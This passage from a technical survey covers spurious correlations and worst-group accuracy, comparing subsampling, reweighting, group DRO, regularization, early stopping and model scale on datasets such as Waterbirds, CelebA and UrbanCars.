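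### Another reason that balance helps

Chaudhuri and colleagues use the tails of the data to explain why subsampling helps. The more extreme examples in a large group push the max-margin boundary toward the small group. After subsampling, the tails of the two groups extend equally far on average, so the boundary is no longer biased toward either group.

This explanation does not require memorization or a large number of features. It implies that subsampling should make little difference if the features have a bounded distribution, such as a uniform one. If memorization is the main cause instead, subsampling should help most when the core feature often predicts the wrong label, whatever the shape of the tails.

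The CelebA and Waterbirds results do not distinguish between the two explanations, because subsampling reduces both the number of points to memorize and the number of extreme examples. Both mechanisms can also operate at the same time, since each makes a large group harder to fit than a small one, creating a geometric skew.

### When discarding data hurts

If the model cannot fit every training example, group weights remain effective and subsampling mainly wastes data. Stromberg and colleagues analyzed this case for last-layer retraining, where a linear classifier on a network's features often has fewer parameters than there are new examples. Their model consists of two Gaussian classes of unequal size and has no spurious attribute. Let *δ* be the number of features divided by the number of examples, *π* the minority class's share of the data, and *r* = (1 - *π*)/*π* the ratio of the class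 sizes. For squared error and large datasets, the weight on the minority class that equalizes the two error rates is

$$\rho = r + (r - 1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

When there are many examples per feature, *δ* is close to zero and the best weight for the minority is the usual ratio *r*. With fewer examples per feature, the best weight is larger than *r*. The table applies the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues to a minority of 20%, for which *r* is 4, with each class mean two noise standard deviations from the origin.

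| Features per example | Best weight | Error with best weight | Error with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.35 | 25 | 10.3% | 26.1% |

Reweighting and subsampling are nearly equivalent when data are plentiful. As data become scarce, subsampling does much worse because it leaves too few examples to estimate the classifier accurately.

The formula for the weight is valid only if *δ* is less than 2*π*. Balancing the classes by subsampling keeps a fraction 2*π* of the examples, so the number of features must be smaller than the number of examples kept. Beyond that point, the minority class has the higher error at any finite weight, however large. As in the analysis by Puli and colleagues, the model's capacity matters relative to the size of the minority, not only relative to the whole dataset.

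Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on images. They trained a ResNet-34 on CelebA to distinguish straight hair from other hair, then retrained its last layer with squared error on small samples of new data. Because most of the network's features carried little information, the researchers based *δ* on the number of dimensions that accounted for 99% of the variance, which was only three. With 20 new examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8, and the larger weight gave much better accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are nearly equal, and neither was the best, possibly because the new data differed slightly from the test data.

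## Strong regularization and early stopping

Group weights keep their effect as long as the model cannot fit every training example. A strong weight penalty keeps even a large network from reaching zero training error, and so does early stopping, which ends training after one or a few passes over the data. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that group DRO works much better under these conditions, while ERM often works much worse.

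### Group DRO and ERM on three datasets

The weight penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where *θ* is all the network's weights. Sagawa and colleagues raised *λ* from 0.0001, the usual value for a ResNet-50, to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For early stopping, they trained the ResNet-50 for one pass through the training data on each dataset, instead of 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. They trained BERT for 3 passes instead of 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

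| Training | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
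| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO with standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, no better than ERM. A strong penalty raised this to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%. Average test accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.5% with the strong penalty and to 91.8% with early stopping.

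Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement when the network fits all the training data. This is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO beat ERM by 17 points under standard training, about two thirds of the lead that regularized group DRO had over ERM with standard training. 300 passes over a small dataset may be too few for the group weights to lose their effect.

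The strong-penalty runs also used a lower learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, to keep training stable, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The comparison between ERM and group DRO is fairer because both used the same settings.

### Why the choice of objective matters again

A group's test loss is its training loss plus a generalization gap:

$$\text{test loss}_g = \text{training loss}_g + \delta_g$$

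Under standard training, the training loss is close to zero for every group, whichever of the two objectives the network minimizes. The objectives then barely differ, and the generalization gap determines how well each group does at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under ERM fell by 59 points between training and test.

Regularization shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group. With the strong penalty, the drop on CelebA was only 3 points for ERM and 7 for group DRO. But the network could no longer fit all the training data, so higher accuracy on some groups meant lower accuracy on others. ERM classified only 40.4% of blond men, its worst group, correctly even in training. Group DRO kept its worst group at 93.4% in training, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

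The gap also remained larger for small groups. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\mid g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big] + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

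Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant to tune. The best value on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. To equalize the two adjusted losses, the network has to reduce the smaller group's training loss to about 0.23 below the larger group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. In ERM the added term would be a constant and would have no effect on training.

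### Early stopping preserves whatever the network learns first

Stopping early seems a strange remedy for a spurious feature that gradient descent learns early and loses slowly. Under ERM it is indeed a bad one. After one pass over Waterbirds, the ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% and an average accuracy of 93.8%, close to what a rule based only on the background would achieve. (Some training accuracies in the early-stopping rows are below the test accuracies, perhaps because they include predictions from the start of the pass, when the network had learned very little.)

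Group DRO changes what the network learns first by giving more weight to groups where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label, which weakens the early push toward that feature. Training can then stop before the network memorizes the minority examples, without leaving it dependent on the background.

A strong weight penalty has a similar effect, which we can calculate for the earlier example with 950 majority and 50 minority points. As the penalty becomes very large, the weights shrink toward zero and the weight vector points along the weighted average of label times input, like the first step of gradient descent.

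Under ERM this average is 1 for the core number and 0.9 for the spurious one. A new minority point has a margin proportional to $(1+z) - 0.9$, where *z* is standard normal, so the classifier gets 46% of these points wrong. With equal total weight on majority and minority, the average for the spurious number is zero and the minority error falls to 16%. Without a penalty, ERM and the reweighted objective both lead to the max-margin classifier, which has a minority error of over 80%. The penalty also nearly eliminates memorization. Even with equal group weights, a minority point's own noise contributes only a tenth as much to its margin as the average core number does.

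In this example the penalty also helps ERM. But if the spurious number were twice as large, the heavily penalized ERM classifier would misclassify more than 99% of new minority points, while equal group weights would still give an error of 16%. The Waterbirds results look more like this second case.

### BERT, reweighting and inexact groups

For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. None improved worst-group accuracy over the default of no penalty, and some lowered it. Early stopping raised it by 11 points under group DRO, so the two kinds of regularization are evidently not interchangeable. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, left BERT out of a test of weight penalties, reasoning that BERT has its own learning schedule and a larger penalty can hurt its performance.

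Regularization should also help ordinary reweighting, since it restores the trade-off between groups. To test this, Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by sampling equally from each, and chose the penalty and stopping time that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
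|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Weighting the groups equally did nearly as well as group DRO on the image datasets, where group DRO also benefited from the adjustment for group size. On MultiNLI, equal weighting did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it gave the smallest group too much weight. Equal weights do not ensure equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit.

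When the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the group DRO solution is also a minimizer of the loss under some fixed weighting, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving group DRO itself. For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, a suitable weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues gave an example with two data points in which group DRO has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

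Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the training groups are imperfect. In another CelebA experiment, the training groups used lipstick in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

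### Data on which interpolation rules out robustness

These experiments leave open whether a better training method could fit every example and still avoid the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no method can. Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and each input has the distribution

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

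The perpendicular vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the core and spurious directions, with lengths $r_c$ and $r_s$. The strength and sign of the spurious correlation are set by *θ*, which lies between -1 and 1. It is 1 in the first environment and a different value, $\theta_2$, in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate over all *θ* from -1 to 1.

Take any two sample sizes above 65, any target for the robust error, and any required margin up to a limit that shrinks with the number of examples. Theorem 1 states that if $\theta_2$ is not too negative, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which the following all hold, each with probability at least 99%:

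- A two-stage method learns a classifier with a robust error below the target.
- The average of label times input separates the training data with at least the required margin.
- Any classifier that a method learns from the data, and that separates them with the required margin, has a robust error of at least 1/2.

In this setting, the classifier with weights $\mu_c$ is robust and fits all the data. But no method can find it reliably, because the data contain too little information to locate one direction in so many dimensions.

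The proof first shows that any part of the weights outside the span of the training inputs has almost no alignment with $\mu_c$ or $\mu_s$. For practical purposes, the classifier is therefore $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so each example depends mostly on its own coefficient $\beta_i$ for its margin. But every example in the first environment also contains the spurious direction, and fitting it adds some of that direction to the weights:

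$$w \cdot \mu_c \approx r_c^2 \sum_{\text{all}} \beta_i, \qquad w \cdot \mu_s \approx r_s^2 \Big( \sum_{\text{first}} \beta_i + \theta_2 \sum_{\text{second}} \beta_i \Big)$$

Suppose the first environment has 800 examples and the second has 100, $\theta_2$ is 0, the spurious direction is twice as long as the core direction, and all coefficients are equal. The spurious alignment is then 4 × 800/900, or about 3.6, times the core alignment. When the correlation reverses, the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

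A classifier could reduce this ratio by giving the second environment much larger coefficients. In this example, they would have to be more than 24 times as large to bring the ratio below 1, which would lower the margin on the first environment relative to the norm of the weights. The theorem accounts for this by assuming a spurious signal strong enough for the required margin. It therefore does not show that every separating classifier fails on a fixed dataset, since one with a smaller margin might do better.

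The successful two-stage method first uses half the data to average label times input separately in each environment. It then uses the other half to combine the two averages, requiring positive examples to have the same mean output in both environments. With $\theta_2 = 0$ and plenty of data, this constraint forces the method to discard the average from the first environment, where the spurious correlation is. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorize the data.

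In simulations, Wald and colleagues found that group DRO and several robustness penalties did better than ERM in low dimensions. Their advantage faded as the number of dimensions grew and the methods began to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, a penalty on the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds stopped working at around 1,000 random features, where the model began to interpolate. With the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average regardless of the number of features.

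The theorem does not depend on how training selects the classifier, so it also applies to modified losses such as those of Kini et al. and Wang et al. These can improve an interpolating model but cannot make it robust on every such problem. However, the proof covers only linear classifiers and requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. It also does not show that avoiding interpolation is enough for robustness, and the heavily penalized ERM network on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% even though it did not interpolate.

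### How a weight penalty affects ordinary regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli explain mathematically why a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature. They analyze ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus *λ* times the squared norm of the weights. The input has a core part and a spurious part, each with *d* numbers, and the label is a linear function of the core part plus independent noise.

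To measure how much a model relies on the spurious part, they replace the core part of each input with that of an unrelated example, $\tilde{x}_{\text{core}}$. They then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\text{core}},\, x_{\text{spu}}),\; y\big)$$

If we put a truck in front of the blue background from a photograph of a boat and the model's output still tends toward "boat", the background must be responsible. A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal{C} = 0$.

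With no penalty and more examples than inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average, because the core part already predicts the label as well as possible and the spurious part adds no information. In the 2020 synthetic data, by contrast, the spurious feature did add information. A penalty changes the solution because spreading weight over two correlated inputs gives a smaller norm than putting it all on one.

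The simplest case has one core number that equals the label and one spurious number, both +1 or -1, with a correlation of *α*. For unlimited data, the formula in their Theorem 1 reduces to

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\alpha^2 \lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

The table applies this to a 95% majority, for which *α* is 0.9.

| Penalty *λ* | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of spurious to core | $\mathcal{C}$ |
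|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The measure peaks at $\lambda = \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ and then falls, but only because a large penalty shrinks the model's whole output. The ratio of the two weights keeps rising toward 0.9, its value in the first step of gradient descent. The ratio is the better guide for classification, which depends only on the sign of the output. At $\lambda = 1$ the output has a size of 0.66 on majority examples and only 0.09 on minority examples, so a little noise would be enough to reverse its sign on the minority.

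In higher dimensions, the bounds on $\mathcal{C}$ depend on the penalty and on two properties of the data. One is how much the spurious part still varies once the core part is known, which is $1-\alpha^2$ in the example. The less it varies, the more easily the model can use it in place of the core part. The other is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance matrix, which is its variance along the direction in which it varies most. Bombari and Mondelli associate a high value with a simple feature, such as a background that changes in only a few ways. When they evened out the variation in the backgrounds of photographs of boats and trucks, the model relied on the backgrounds less.

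People usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training set. According to Proposition 5.3, this conflicts with avoiding the spurious feature. With more examples than inputs, a small penalty reduces the test loss by suppressing noise. If the numbers in the core part are uncorrelated with variance 1, and there are enough examples, $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising at the penalty with the lowest test loss. Tuning on ordinary validation data therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious part more than an unpenalized model would.

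In Subramonian and colleagues' theory of ridge regression, by contrast, an intermediate penalty or training time can be best for limiting differences in error between groups. They compare the error gap under one model trained on both groups with the gap under two separate models, one per group. A well-chosen penalty can keep the shared model from widening the gap. The two results are compatible because this one concerns unequal error, not the use of a spurious feature. The shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are equally large and no spurious correlation exists.

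### The penalty hidden in random features

Removing the penalty does not remove the problem in an overparameterized model. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it still relied on the spurious feature when *λ* was close to zero. They explain this with a random-features model. If the number of features *p* grows somewhat faster than the number of examples *n*, the model's predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with a penalty of

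$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda$$

The constant $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function, and $\tilde{\mu}$ measures the rest. The first term is positive even at *λ* = 0. The nonlinear part of the random features acts like independent noise on each example, which lets the model fit the labels exactly. The linear part, which carries over to new inputs, behaves as if it were penalized.

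For 2,000 examples and *d* = 400, the hidden penalty is about 0.05 with the common tanh activation, which is enough to make the model clearly rely on the spurious part. With an almost linear activation, the penalty is about 0.005 and the model barely relies on it. This explanation doesn't require noisy core features or a separate minority group. But it assumes squared error without group weights, so it is more relevant to ERM than to the failure of reweighting.

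### Penalties on the learned features

More recent methods penalize a network's features instead of its weights. Wen and colleagues collect the last hidden layer's outputs into a matrix and add two penalties. The nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, favors features that vary in few directions. The squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries, keeps the first penalty from discarding useful features that are correlated with others. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

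| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| ERM with a weight penalty on the last layer | 78.9 | 44.8 |
| ERM with penalties on the features | 79.8 | 52.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Group DRO with penalties on the features | 88.8 | 91.4 |

The penalty in the second row applied only to the last layer. The strong penalty in the 2019 result, which lowered ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%, applied to every layer and prevented the network from fitting the minority, so the two results may not conflict. Wen and colleagues also took the numbers without penalties from earlier papers, so some of the difference may come from the training setup. On Waterbirds, the weight penalty did nearly as well as the penalties on the features.

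As with last-layer retraining and subsampling, the gain on CelebA may partly reflect the balance between hair colors. As the penalties grew, accuracy rose for both blond groups and fell for both non-blond groups. When Wen and colleagues made non-blond people the rare class instead, the pattern reversed. The penalties therefore seem to shift predictions toward the rarer class.

Ordinary weight penalties can also distort comparisons between more elaborate methods. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studied methods that use masks to mark the irrelevant parts of training images. On one dataset, the worst-group accuracy of the methods with a weight penalty depended strongly on the size of the penalty but hardly at all on the share of images that had masks. If researchers tune the penalty for only one method, they could easily attribute the penalty's effect to the masks.

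Park and colleagues use group labels to target the penalty more precisely. Their penalty, derived from their formula for worst-group error, discourages the classifier from responding to the background and rewards it for responding to the class. Combined with a worst-group loss, it reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, about the same as the best 2019 result, and 91.4% on CelebA, slightly better than the best 2019 result. On MetaShift, another image dataset, it reached 86.7%, versus 85.6% for group DRO and 82.6% for ERM. The method of Wen and colleagues reached only 72.1% on MetaShift, so a penalty that does not distinguish core from spurious features can still hurt performance.

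## Model width, depth and pretraining scale

When Sagawa and colleagues trained models with reweighting in 2020, the larger ones did worse on minority groups. Most models today are pretrained on a large general dataset, and the people who adapt them rarely have group labels. Under those conditions, larger models usually do about as well as smaller ones on the worst group, or better. The exceptions depend on the dataset and training details.

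### Image-text models without further training

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned images to match pictures with descriptions. To classify a picture, one writes a description of each class and chooses the one the model rates as the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is not trained on the task itself.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They used ImageNet to measure overall accuracy, and also tested the models on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is a set of collages in which the classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars. It has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object such as a traffic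 light or a cow, and both can be misleading.

The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of scale and accuracy. The correlation is 1 if accuracy always increases with scale and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Scale | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Large models often have more training data and newer designs too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 sets of such models, which gave 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the pairs, but its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

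The UrbanCars results are weak evidence that size itself makes a model rely more on spurious attributes. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, often by 20 points or more. In one set of four CLIP models, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% in order of increasing size. The average drop comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine pairs lost an average of 15 points. The other 17 pairs gained an average of 1.5 points.

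Worst-group accuracy in zero-shot tests also depends on the wording of the descriptions. If the wording makes a model favor "urban", it will misclassify many country cars whatever the background. When Sarridis and colleagues switched to 80 general-purpose templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. *From What to How* (2025) measured how well CLIP's match scores separate true pictures of a class from pictures that merely contain something associated with it, which does not depend on the cutoff between classes. Larger CLIP models consistently did better on this measure.

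Sarridis and colleagues found one pattern that suggests larger models make more use of context. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when both spurious attributes agreed with the label, but only 0.16 when both disagreed. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

None of these tests shows whether a model has memorized exceptions, because the models never trained on CelebA or UrbanCars and so had no minority examples from them to memorize.

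### The amount and quality of pretraining data

The 2026 study includes a group of datasets that allows a closer look at the amount of data. The CommonPool datasets are unfiltered collections of different sizes from the same source, and DataComp-1B is a filtered collection the same size as the billion-pair CommonPool. The table gives average accuracies, in percent, for the models trained on each dataset.

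| Training data | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million pairs | 3.8 | 44.4 | 21.2 |
| CommonPool, 128 million | 23.8 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| CommonPool, 1 billion | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion | 74.7 | 82.1 | 60.8 |
| DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |

On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose with the amount of data up to a billion pairs and then levelled off. The models trained on the least data could hardly recognize anything, so their low worst-group accuracy is weak evidence that they rely on spurious attributes. These models probably account for some of the overall correlation with data size.

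Sarridis and colleagues put more emphasis on data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The paper attributes the whole 25-point gap to curation. But models trained on the filtered and unfiltered billion-pair datasets in the table had the same UrbanCars accuracy, although filtering helped a lot on CelebA. Curation evidently helps with some spurious attributes more than others, and differences in model design may account for part of the gap.

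An older comparison also suggests that more data does not guarantee less reliance on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) used the Waterbirds dataset to test a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. CLIPpy, which has a different design and was trained on only 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

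UrbanCars and Waterbirds are both collages. CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, was meant to test models on ordinary photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animals, divided by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal, such as a polar bear on grass for the uncommon group. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model it examined was more than 5% less accurate on the uncommon photographs.

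The background may not be the main reason for the accuracy gaps on CounterAnimal, however. Two of the stronger models had gaps of about 10% and 6%, which hardly changed with a method that separates the animal from its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy mostly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. A smaller gap in a larger model could therefore mean that the model is better at recognizing animals from unusual angles, which makes CounterAnimal a poor measure of how model size affects reliance on backgrounds.

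### Language models after post-training

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Post-training is further training that teaches a pretrained language model to respond in a desired way. Either 10% or 90% of the post-training examples were spurious.

The paper used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. The table gives percent accuracy on one of the instruction tasks.

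| Spurious examples | Method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | DPO | 37.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| 90% | DPO | 35.8 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| 90% | KTO | 45.0 | 33.0 | 41.6 |
| 90% | SFT | 33.8 | 33.4 | 31.4 |

Larger models did better with DPO and slightly worse with SFT. The order can also change with the task. On another instruction task with 10% spurious examples, the smallest model reached 34.0% accuracy with DPO, while the two larger ones reached about 1% or less. The models differ in more than size, since the smallest comes from a later Llama release. Still, these results make it hard to claim that larger language models are in general more robust or less robust.

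### Width and depth under ERM

Pham and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of size better, though on older and much smaller networks. They trained BERT and three kinds of image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet), and varied depth and width separately. The ResNets ranged from 18 to 152 layers. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA task and a second CelebA task in which the label is lipstick and the spurious attribute is earrings. Some networks were pretrained and others started from random weights. They trained all the networks with ERM until they fitted nearly all of the training data.

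Size did not hurt worst-group accuracy in any of these settings. Among networks with random starting weights, it made almost no difference. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while neither CelebA task showed a clear change. On Waterbirds, going from the 18-layer to the 152-layer ResNet reduced worst-group error by about 18%. (Pham and colleagues do not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points.)

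They repeated the experiments on reshuffled data to check that the trends were consistent, but they used the same learning rate and weight penalty for every model size within a series. These settings can change worst-group accuracy considerably, so some sizes may have been at a disadvantage.

The results are compatible with the 2020 experiments partly because the objective was different. In those experiments, small models did well on the minority only with reweighting. Under ERM they already did poorly, so a larger model could not do much worse.

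The starting representation also differed, since neither of the 2020 image experiments fine-tuned a pretrained network. A larger pretrained network may start with better features than a smaller one, which would leave it with fewer examples to memorize.

In the earlier linear example with 1,000 points, the core noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the smallest-norm classifier misclassified over 80% of new minority points. If we halve that standard deviation and keep everything else the same, including the 50 minority points, the best core weight is about 1.2 and the best spurious weight about 0.55. The error on new minority points falls to about 15%, even though the model is just as overparameterized and still fits every training point.

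### What pretraining does for the minority

Pretraining does not remove the need for minority examples, which contradict the spurious correlation. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied inference and paraphrase tasks on sentence pairs. They found that pretrained models did better because they could generalize from a few minority examples. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

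This is consistent with the idea that a model can either memorize minority examples or learn from them. A model with good features may need only a few counterexamples to learn which feature matters. It also suggests a limit to the benefits of scale, since even a larger pretrained model needs some evidence against the spurious feature. Tu and colleagues found that training on suitable additional tasks helped when counterexamples were extremely rare, mainly because the models then generalized better from the few they had.

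The kind of pretraining can matter as much as model size. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) compared several pretrained models under ERM in *AGRO*, which also introduces a method for finding groups automatically. The table gives the models' MultiNLI results in percent.

| Model | Batch size | Passes over the data | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 32 | 3 | 82.8 | 65.9 | 17.0 |
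| RoBERTa-Base | 32 | 3 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 128 | 15 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 9.7 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 128 | 15 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 2.2 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 128 | 15 | 90.9 | 80.6 | 10.2 |

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that larger size and better pretraining raise both accuracies but leave the gap between them unchanged. The table does not support this, since the gap ranges from 17.0 to 2.2 points. Only the two DeBERTa models allow a direct comparison of sizes, and the larger one did worse on the worst group.

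The 84.8% for DeBERTa-Base is doubtful because the paper's main results give 75.8% for what appears to be the same model. With the lower figure, the gap is about 11 points for the base model and 10 for the large one, which agrees with the paper's conclusion. The other rows differ in pretraining or training settings, so they do not show the effect of size. Training RoBERTa-Base longer with a larger batch was enough to raise its worst-group accuracy by more than 4 points.

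Paranjape and colleagues trained two image models with different pretraining on Waterbirds. After ordinary ERM, ViT, the older and smaller model, classified 52.6% of waterbirds on land correctly, while BEiT-Large classified 90.2% correctly. Yet after ERM on CelebA, BEiT-Large classified only 39.6% of blond men correctly. A model can therefore be accurate despite one spurious attribute and fail badly on another. Pham and colleagues likewise found that larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Pretraining may give a network more information about birds than about the boundary between blond and other hair, though the rarity of blond hair may again play a part.

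### Errors in the features or in the classifier

In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and Kumar asked whether a large network's errors on minority groups come from its learned features or its classification layer. If the features are good but the network combines them badly, one can correct its predictions without making it smaller. In some settings, networks trained with ordinary ERM learned features that separated the groups reasonably well. Their outputs for the minority were also consistently shifted, so errors could come from a misplaced decision threshold.

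They tested two corrections. One retrains only the last layer, for instance after subsampling the majority. The other leaves the whole network alone and changes the cutoff for each value of the spurious attribute. Instead of comparing the output with zero, a two-class classifier then predicts +1 when

$$f(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the output and the threshold *t* depends on the attribute *a* of the example. If a water background raises every output by 2, a threshold of 2 for pictures with water removes the effect. One can choose the thresholds on validation data.

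With these corrections, larger models could have lower worst-group error as well as lower average error, so some of the apparent harm from size can come from the final decision rather than from missing features. Menon and colleagues also found the corrections competitive with methods that change training. But thresholds that depend on the attribute need its value for every new example, whereas methods such as group DRO need it only during training. A threshold also cannot help if the network's outputs for the two classes overlap almost completely within a group.

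### Scaling with balanced classes

In several of the datasets, the minority group also belongs to the rarer class. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, and CivilComments has nearly 8 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. Balancing the classes requires only the class labels already used in ordinary training, not group labels.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* compared three ways to balance classes: discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class's examples more weight in the loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, the last two methods raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it collapsed during long training and ended no higher than without balancing. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because training repeats the same few minority examples or gives them very large weights. Careful early stopping seemed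 to prevent the collapse.

Discarding examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA, where it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It hurts on Waterbirds because one minority group, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of that group's 184 examples. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the best results came from discarding part of the larger class and sampling the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference.

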